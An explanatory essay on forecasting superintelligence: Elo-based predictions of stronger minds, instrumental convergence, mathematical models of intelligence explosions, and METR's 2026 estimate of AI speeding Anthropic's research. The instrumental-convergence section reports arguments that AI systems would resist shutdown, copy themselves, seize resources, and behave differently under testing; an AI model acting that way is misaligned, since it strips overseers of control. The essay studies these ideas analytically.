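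An AI system that designs a more capable successor faces the same problem as those programmers, and in an intelligence explosion the problem would recur with every generation. If each system has a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, and nothing later repairs a failure, the original goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. A forecaster who knew the first system's goals perfectly and assumed the last system shared them would probably be wrong.

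### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky's alternative is to predict the results of a smarter mind's actions rather than the actions themselves. Arbital's term for this state of mind is *Vingean uncertainty*. As a program gets better at something, people become less sure exactly what it will do but more sure of the result.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is *d* points above an opponent's, the higher-rated player's expected score is:

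expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, when the gap is 400 points, and 1/1.01, or about 0.99, when it is 800. In a hundred games with an 800-point gap, the weaker player should expect to score about one point, perhaps from one win or two draws.

The weaker player can't name the moves that will produce these losses, because if he could, he would play them himself. Yet he can predict the result much better than he could against an equal, where the formula gives 0.5. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could make the same prediction from the ratings.

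Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show what this confidence depends on. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human opponent writes down how likely each legal move seems. RandomBlue then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The human is exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but RandomBlue is a far worse player. If the human assigns a total probability of 5% to serious blunders on each move, RandomBlue has about an 87% chance of making at least one in forty moves.

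A strange move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the human missed, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake. The human knows that Deep Blue picks its moves in order to win, which isn't in the list of probabilities.

### What the chessboard supplies

Predicting the winner is easy partly because everyone knows what the players want. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's games because he knows Kasparov's motivations "within the confines of the chess board".

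Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that the stronger player has secretly bet on losing. A strong player who wants to lose can do so almost every time, so the expected score falls from 0.99 to about 0.5, which is what we would expect if the player had no 800-point advantage. Making the player even stronger wouldn't raise the expected score, because the result would depend even more on what the player wants.

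In 1998 Bostrom argued that people would know a superintelligence's goals because they would have chosen them. If its makers avoided serious mistakes, it would have the values they gave it and would gradually rearrange the world to satisfy them as fully as possible. To predict the future, people would mainly need to know who would build it and what they valued. Avoiding serious mistakes now looks much harder than this suggests. AI companies train their models to behave in certain ways, but they can't write goals directly into a model's weights or reliably read them off afterwards.

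Even people who knew a superintelligence's goal might not be able to predict what the world would look like if it succeeded. Bostrom asked what a universe with as much pleasure as possible would be like. Nobody knows, so a superintelligence that set out to maximise pleasure could succeed in a way nobody had pictured.

Chess also has fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence in the world at large would have no such boundary. If it were competing with a company, it might undercut the company's prices, hire away its staff, win over its regulators, or use a technology that nobody there had heard of.

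Having more options makes a superintelligence more likely to succeed, so people could still predict that it would succeed. They would find it much harder to predict everything else. In chess, only the result counts, not how many pawns the winner gave up. But if a superintelligence set out to eliminate malaria, people would care whether it used a vaccine, wiped out mosquitoes, or did something far worse. They could correctly predict the end of malaria but fail to predict consequences that mattered more.

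The Elo forecast also needs a record of past games, and nobody has one for superintelligences. Even with one, ratings would be less useful if several superintelligences of similar ability had conflicting goals. The formula gives evenly matched players an expected score of 0.5 each, so people might know what each superintelligence wanted and still be unable to predict which would prevail.

### Aims that many goals share

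A forecaster can predict some of a chess player's behaviour without knowing his goal. Whether the player wants to win or lose, he needs to reach the board, and he won't want the organisers to send him home before the game starts.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist attempts to turn it off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources, unless its designers took special precautions. It would do these things because it can't play chess while switched off and can play better with more computing power.

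Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the name *instrumental convergence* to the claim that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate aims in many situations. His list includes surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. If this is right, people can predict some of what a superintelligence will do without knowing its final goal. For example, they can expect it to compete with them for resources, which they also need.

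Arbital applies similar reasoning to an alien machine. People who found superconducting cables in it could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

Critics object that an aim can be useful without being worth pursuing. An AI system that has to book a train ticket by noon has little use for another data centre, and if it tried to seize one, someone might shut it down before it booked the ticket. Nielsen remarked in 1998 that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent beings might not want to dominate others.

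Defenders of the thesis reply that extra resources nearly always raise the chance of success a little. With another data centre, the system could check the booking a million more times and be slightly surer that it had gone through. But a system would have reason to seek those resources only if it pursued even tiny increases in probability. A system designed to stop once it was 99% sure would have no reason to continue. The thesis therefore applies best to AI systems that have ambitious, open-ended goals and a real prospect of carrying out their plans without being stopped.

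People also disagree about how many goals lead to these aims. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), proved that in certain idealised environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open, which can mean avoiding shutdown. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one final state, staying on gives a choice of nine others, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the one the AI wants most. Staying on is then best nine times out of ten.

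The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached more mixed conclusions in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance, and give themselves more choices later. He found no similar tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument offers at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

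These results are about goals picked at random, but AI companies don't pick goals that way, which could make the prediction more or less accurate. A company can train its models to shut down when told to. But it also trains them to finish long, difficult projects, and a model might learn to secure money, computing power and freedom from interruption because they help it finish. Theorems about random goals can't show which kind of training would influence a particular system more. Tests of that system would be better evidence, though it might behave differently if it knew it was being tested.

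Even where the thesis holds, it predicts very little detail. Chimpanzees could have correctly predicted that the first humans would seek resources, but they would have pictured fruit trees, not uranium. They also couldn't have predicted whether humans would take those resources, make them or trade for them. The thesis is most specific about matter and energy, which every physical activity uses. In 1998 Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That would make sense for AIs with a great many different goals, but not for one that wanted to leave the rest of the universe alone.

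## What can mathematical models say about how fast AI would improve?

How soon a superintelligence might exist depends on how quickly each improvement in AI leads to the next. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this with equations much like those for compound interest. People can use the equations to work out what would have to be true for progress to become explosive, and what to measure to find out whether it will. The equations alone don't give dates, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into them.

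### The basic equation

Many recent models use this equation, or one that reduces to it:

dA/dt = kA^r

*A* is some measure of how capable AI is, and *t* is time, so dA/dt is the rate at which capability is rising. Doubling the constant *k* makes everything happen twice as fast. The *returns exponent*, *r*, determines how much the rate of improvement changes as AI gets better. If r = 0, AI improves at the same rate however capable it is. If r = 1, AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. If r = 2, AI that is twice as capable improves four times as fast.

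Small differences in *r* have large effects, but not at first. Suppose capability starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year:

| Time | r = 0.9 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 1 year | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 5 years | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 years | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 22,026 | no finite value |

In all three columns, the first doubling of capability takes about eight months. When r = 1, every later doubling takes just as long. When r = 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. When r = 1.1, each takes about 7% less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Growth like this, which would pass every finite level before a fixed date, is called *singular growth*.

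After one year, the highest figure is only about 11% above the lowest, so a forecaster whose capability tests were accurate to within 10% could hardly tell the columns apart. Real forecasting would be even harder, because *k* is also unknown. With r = 0.9 and *k* = 1.11 instead of 1, capability also reaches 2.87 after a year, but only about 1,760 by year ten.

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure anyone in the field believes capability will really become infinite. People who use these models generally expect them to fit part of the rise and then stop fitting. The exponent r would still matter a great deal. If capability were limited to a million times its starting level, and the limit didn't slow growth beforehand, capability would reach it after about 7.5 years if r = 1.1, 14 years if r = 1, and 30 years if r = 0.9.

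### Where the exponent comes from

The returns exponent needn't be a pure guess. Several recent models derive it from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. As Ord presents it, the central equation is:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's theory, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols stand for things that slow research down:

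- λ (lambda) measures *duplicated effort*. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ = 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating.
- β (beta) measures how quickly *ideas get harder to find*. If β = 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of technology falls by about 29% each time technology doubles.

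If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, technology can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply researchers much more directly. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people, and let *A* now measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research labour is then the amount of computing power, *C*, times *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives:

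dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant corresponding to *k*. The returns exponent is therefore 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

For example, take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. When software efficiency doubles, there are twice as many AI researchers, and they get about 1.52 times as much done. But ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by about 0.71. Together, these effects make the growth rate about 7% higher than before, as in the r = 1.1 column of the table. If instead λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the growth rate falls by about 7% with each doubling, as in the r = 0.9 column.

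Many papers also use the letter *r* for a different quantity, the *returns ratio* λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The ratio comes from the same equation. If the number of researchers doubles at regular intervals, software efficiency grows at a steady rate only when the gain from extra researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, this happens when efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of effort.

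Both versions of *r* exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but they aren't otherwise interchangeable. A returns ratio of 1.2 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, or from λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1. The returns exponent is 1.1 in the first case and 1.02 in the second. With the same starting point and *k* as in the table, the first case reaches a singularity after ten years and the second after fifty. Readers who see "r = 1.2" in a paper therefore need to check which *r* it is.

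This derivation also assumes that every extra copy of an AI system counts as an extra researcher. If copies with the same training tend to have the same ideas, as Salvaggio suggests, they will duplicate more effort than people do. λ would then be lower for AI than for human researchers, and estimates based on human research would be too optimistic. The equation also has no separate term for experiments, which need their own computing power.

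However, the model may underestimate how fast AI would improve. More efficient software gives a company more AI researchers, but not more intelligent ones. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards the model as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. He thinks nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

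### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With the equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth is exponential, slower than exponential, or singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that there is another possibility, which this equation leaves out.

To find it, he replaces kA^r with any formula f(A) that stays positive. Since f(A) is the current rate of improvement, a small gain in capability, dA, takes a time of dA/f(A). Climbing from the starting level to infinity takes the sum of these times, which is the integral of 1/f(A). If the total is finite, growth is singular. In the r = 1.1 example, the total is exactly ten years.

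*Super-exponential* growth, which in time overtakes every exponential curve, requires less than this. The percentage growth rate only has to keep rising past every limit as capability rises. Ord's main example is:

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises forever, but too slowly for capability to become infinite in a finite time. If capability starts at 2 and time is in years, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, and 1.1 million after three. By year ten, it is a number with more than 6,600 digits.

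Growth like this could arise if AI researchers each picked up a few ideas from the others. Suppose each one's output rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then double what each one produces, and total progress would follow A log A. Ord found that Kurzweil had proposed the same equation in a 2003 exchange, partly because it avoids infinities. Ord admits that A log A falls in a narrow range between exponential and singular growth, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily move progress outside that range.

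A curve without a singularity can grow faster than one with a singularity over the range people care about. If capability starts at 2 and follows the r = 1.1 equation, it reaches about 4,300 after five years and becomes infinite after a little over nine. From the same starting point, the A log A curve never becomes infinite, but after five years it has reached a number with 45 digits. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on how it grows as capability approaches infinity, far beyond the range people care about.

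### Improvement in steps

All of these equations assume that AI improves continuously, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help develop the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*, and he also uses the term for other feedback loops, such as designing and manufacturing a better chip.

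Continuous equations work well when the steps are very short. If a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and people often hear a smooth rise. The steps in AI development can last months or years, which changes the mathematics considerably.

If AI capability A improves continuously at the rate dA/dt = A², starting from 1 and with time measured in years, it becomes infinite after one year, which is a singularity. If AI instead improves once a year, and each gain is the square of the current level, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is still super-exponential, but steps of a fixed length can't produce a singularity, however quickly the gains grow, because only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date and each one adds a finite amount.

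A singularity is possible only if the steps themselves get shorter. Ord's theorem states exactly when this happens. Growth in steps is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to more than any finite amount.

If the generation times add up to a finite total, infinitely many steps happen before a fixed date. Capability then passes every finite level by that date if the total gain is unlimited, but stays within a finite limit if the total gain is finite. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many steps happen before any date, so capability is still finite.

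Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the first step takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The first ten years would contain more than 12,000 steps, but the total time is still infinite, so there would be no singularity even if every step multiplied capability by 2^A. Now suppose the times shrink very slightly faster, so that step *n* takes 1/n^1.01 years, and that step adds only 1/n to capability. Capability would then pass every finite level within about 101 years, even though the gains keep getting smaller.

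This is why Ord thinks people should measure generation time as well as the more familiar *doubling time*, the time capability takes to double. In the example with yearly steps, the average doubling time falls from a year during the first step to about a month during the fifth. Each trip round the loop still takes a year, but someone who measured only the doubling time might wrongly expect it to reach zero on a particular date.

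### Solomonoff's example with a floor

The clearest example of shrinking generation times is the speed explosion described earlier, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In it, AI researchers double their own computing speed after 2 years, then after another year, then after another 6 months, and so on up to year four.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, however fast the researchers think, because they have to wait for a factory to make the chips:

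| Speed compared with the start | Year reached with no floor | Year reached with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 times | 3.875 | 4 |
| 64 times | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 1,024 times | 3.996 | 5.25 |

The floor on generation time makes no difference until computer speed reaches 16 times its starting level. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth. The floor therefore rules out a singularity at year four or any other time, but by year ten computers would still be about 540 million times as fast as at the start.

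Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its own instructions and tools, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have considered AI systems that speed up their own training, so that each generation takes less time to produce than the last, but they don't suggest that this could go on forever. Ord therefore regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal case when the feedback loop takes real time, although it appears to be a narrow exception in continuous models.

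### What measurements can't settle

Ord's results show why measuring the returns exponent over the next few years wouldn't be enough to tell researchers whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

Suppose researchers measure an exponent of r = 1.1 from a capability of 1 to a capability of 1,000, which takes about five years. Growth is singular if the exponent stays at 1.1, but becomes slower than exponential if it then drops to 0.9 because the easy improvements have run out. The five years of data are the same in both cases. Likewise, an exponent of 0.9 up to 1,000 doesn't rule out one of 1.1 beyond it. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody can measure yet.

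Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as evidence against one. He also suggests asking how the exponent has been changing, and how far and how quickly generation times could fall. Because generation times are important, he thinks it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report them.

Measurement errors matter most when the true value is close to the border. Suppose researchers estimate the returns exponent at 1.05, give or take 0.1. With the starting point and *k* used in the first table, an exponent of 1.05 leads to a singularity in 20 years, 1.15 leads to one in less than seven, and 0.95 leads to none. More precise data would narrow the range, but Ord describes current measurements of intelligence as rough and noisy.

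An accelerating trend also doesn't show what kind of acceleration it is. Suppose a measure of AI capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under the equation dA/dt = kA^r, a rising growth rate implies that r is greater than 1 and that capability will reach a singularity, becoming infinite at a finite date. But if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, capability grows about 310-fold in the first year and remains finite on every later date.

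### How the choice of measure changes the curve

Even with perfect data, modelers would still have to decide what *A* should measure. In the Elo chess ratings described earlier, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score ten times the opponent's. A program that gains 50 points a year is improving linearly in Elo, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows by a third every year, which is exponential. Ord points out that people who describe chess programs as improving "only linearly" are relying on a choice of scale.

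Whether growth is super-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. If capability grows as e^(t²), it eventually overtakes every exponential, but its logarithm grows only as t², which is slower than exponential. So two researchers who measure capability on different scales could agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether its progress is super-exponential.

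Singular growth is much less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity grows past every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. More generally, if neither of two measures can grow without limit unless the other does too, then either both have a singularity on the same date or neither has one.

Some common measures don't meet this condition. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred, then to one in a thousand. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises tenfold each time, while the success rate goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If the system stopped making mistakes, the number of tasks between mistakes would become infinite, but the success rate would only reach 100%. Ord compares this with what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how they describe something rather than from the thing itself.

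METR's *time horizon* has a similar weakness. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon could perfectly complete tasks of any length, provided they were the kind METR tests, but it might still be bad at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas. Efficiency may have the same problem, because a system with unlimited computing power could still do poorly at work whose answers nobody can reliably check.

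Chalmers's argument for an explosion doesn't assume that intelligence is a single thing. He imagines one capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming AI systems, and asks which other capacities increase with it. On this view, programming ability could explode without improving political judgment much. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with a self-amplifying capacity than that happiness would. But he adds that AI systems with greater design ability might also be better at creating happy systems, even if they weren't happy themselves. A single number *A* can't represent which capacities an explosion would improve.

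### Phases and ceilings

If generation times have a floor and capability has a ceiling, an intelligence explosion wouldn't follow one simple curve. Ord thinks it might go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work, and generation times fall. The growth rate keeps rising, so progress is super-exponential.
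3. Generation times reach their floor. Progress is exponential again, but much faster than when people did the research.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Exponential growth returns in phase 3 only if each generation still improves capability by a fixed percentage. If each generation adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear. A super-exponential model might fit phase 2 very well and then fail as soon as generation times stopped falling. To predict that change, a forecaster in the middle of phase 2 would need to know the shortest possible generation time, and the growth so far might give little sign of it.

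A simple way to model a ceiling is to subtract a term that starts small and grows:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

*K* is the ceiling on capability. If K = 1,000, capability grows at 99% of its full rate when it is at 10, at half the full rate at 500, and not at all at 1,000. Early on, the curve looks almost exactly like an exponential with no ceiling, so early growth gives very little information about how high capability will go.

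A ceiling on AI improvement could exist at many levels. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and would fail to predict chaotic systems. There are lower ceilings on what anyone can do with the energy of one star, with silicon chips, or with neural networks. An AI system might also lack training data on things that people know but have never written down, or be unable to manage its own growing complexity. Ord criticises people who assume that an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself and then treat the resulting AI as perfectly rational. If the ceiling depends on the kind of AI that starts the explosion, explosions that start from different kinds of AI could end at very different levels of capability.

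Ord also warns against being reassured by the absence of a singularity. Suppose AI made AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. If capability would have doubled every year with human researchers, it would now double ten times a year, rising about a thousandfold annually. A government that took two years to pass a law would face what would have been twenty years of progress at the old pace.

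### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

Philosophers have argued about whether there is good reason to expect explosive growth. Chalmers's case for it depends on what he calls a *proportionality thesis*, that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. Suppose an AI system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and can therefore design a system 10% more intelligent than itself. If this continues, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The thesis only needs to hold until the systems reach superintelligence.

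The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that an endless series of shrinking improvements can approach a limit, as the halving gains described earlier do. Chalmers replied that his argument already excludes this, because he counts a system as the next generation only if it beats its designer by at least a fixed amount. This reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show that there will always be a next generation that meets this requirement, and Chalmers agrees that this is open to question.

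The proportionality thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes. 49 generations would take nearly half a century at a year each, but less than a year at a week each. Chalmers expected AI to run on much faster hardware than the brain, so he thought the later steps would be quick. But in his conclusion, "soon" meant only within decades.

His evidence for the thesis comes partly from the history of computing. He argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing helped design the computer while the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of a field, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high over many rounds of self-improvement.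 He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't establish a link between intelligence and design ability.

Both criticisms seem right. But the point about single observations, such as the high returns in the 1940s, also limits what critics can prove, because low returns in one period don't show that returns will stay low.

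Thorstad has similar doubts about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument. In Bostrom's model, intelligence increases at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system. Bostrom suggested several reasons why improvement might be easy, such as that AI systems could be given far more to read or run on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements would help, but finds no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence.

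He also argues more broadly against the growth that a singularity would require. One of his main objections is that good ideas become harder to find, and he argues that replacing human researchers with AI doesn't change this, because the difficulty lies in the problems. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. For computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept chips improving at the same pace only by spending vastly more on research.

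This objection is about β, and its force depends on how β compares with λ. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. In Solomonoff's example, each doubling also doubles the amount of research that AI can do. If that 14% increase continued, the doublings would take 2 years, then about 1.1, then about 0.65, and infinitely many would fit into less than five years. If each doubling needed twice as much research as the last, every doubling would take two years, and growth would slow only if the research needed more than doubled each time. The calculation favors Solomonoff's conclusion because it ignores duplicated effort and the time it takes to build factories, but it shows that ideas can become harder to find without stopping an explosion.

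Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Mining materials, building factories and generating power all take time, and as with partly automated research, the steps that can't go faster limit the whole process. In Thorstad's example, they limit it to a tenfold speed-up. This agrees with Ord's reasons for expecting a floor on generation time. It is a strong objection to singular growth but a much weaker one to dangerous growth, because a tenfold speed-up is the case that worries Ord.

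Thorstad also argues that physical limits will slow progress. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them onto a chip makes the chip harder to cool. Chalmers accepts that limits exist but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the highest possible level. Both could be right, because chips could stop improving soon while software could still get much better.

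Another objection is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad reports that in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponentially more computing power has produced at best linear gains. These results depend partly on the scale used to measure performance, as with Elo ratings. Chalmers accepted that his argument almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure of intelligence, perhaps a logarithmic one. Thorstad can fairly ask defenders of the argument to name a measure on which growth is explosive, and to explain why a high score on it would give AI extraordinary powers. A good answer would use a measure of how well AI does AI research, since the feedback loop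 depends on that.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the singularity need especially strong evidence because their claim is extraordinary. How extraordinary it is depends on the version. He disputes the version in which AI's intelligence keeps growing at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude above people's. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, he notes, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. But that would be more than fast enough for Chalmers, who allowed decades for a hundredfold increase. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on these criticisms, treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could soon change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety. That weaker claim doesn't require a returns exponent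 above 1, or generation times that shrink towards zero.

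## What do the measurements show about AI speeding up AI research?

Until recently, nearly all the evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research came from the companies doing the research. The best outside evidence so far is the study in which METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR examined the company's internal records for eleven weeks in 2026 and concluded that AI was probably the main reason for the speedup. It is much harder to tell whether the pace will keep rising, and the measurements of this are weaker.

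### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and analysed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

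The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score so that researchers can compare models released years apart. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers the uncertainty in one way of analysing the data. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, the 1.9 estimate is probably too high, because scores that start too low make the later rise look steeper than it was.

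METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true multiple could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3. A year would bring about 16 months of progress at the old pace if the multiple were 1.3, and three years if it were 3. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, such as fixing a program so that it passes tests. METR was less sure about broader work, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

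Part of the evidence comes from models that the public has never seen. Anthropic had itself published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models. There were three of these, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

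In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model with no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Telling a single jump from a lasting increase in pace requires models that come after the jump. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year, a one-time jump of 9 points and a lasting increase to 19 points a year would both give a gain of 19 points after one year. After two years, the gains would be 29 and 38 points. Still, three models covering a few months can't show how long the faster pace will last.

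The choice of tests matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's because it contains more programming and other multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely, because he thinks programming skill matters more for starting a feedback loop. But programming tasks tend to have answers that a computer can check, and AI companies can train models most easily on such tasks, so progress on them may be faster than progress in general.

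METR says it might have overestimated the acceleration, partly because of this focus on checkable tasks. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. METR also says the estimate might be too low, because some growth rates have risen further very recently and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

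### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that the speedup in Anthropic's progress wasn't caused by faster growth in the computing power it uses for training. That computing power kept growing, though, and some of Anthropic's progress came from that growth. A software intelligence explosion would have to keep accelerating without it, so the study didn't observe the conditions under which one would happen.

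METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. If the pace rose only to 1.3, AI would have added 0.24. The 80% figure is very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains why METR didn't give those other causes more weight. A hiring spree, a large new supply of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it has lasted so long. This argument is stronger for hiring than for breakthroughs, because a company can keep benefiting from a new method for years. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, a way of training models by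 rewarding success, which let the same amount of research produce more progress.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Similarly, if AI made someone twelve times faster at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would finish the whole job only about twice as fast.

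METR also has its own reasons to distrust people's impressions. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR experiment from the first half of 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. In a later METR survey, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR (2026) suspects this was because they remembered earlier gaps between how productive people felt and how productive they were.

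Repeating the experiment with current tools would help, but this has become difficult. METR started a new trial in August 2025, and many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of the tasks without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate AI's effect. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably tell how much time they spent on each task.

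Measuring output avoids relying on people's impressions of their own productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applied several economic models to this increase, and all of them implied that AI coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. But he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the eightfold increase is just longer code for the same work. Some of his colleagues disagree with his argument.

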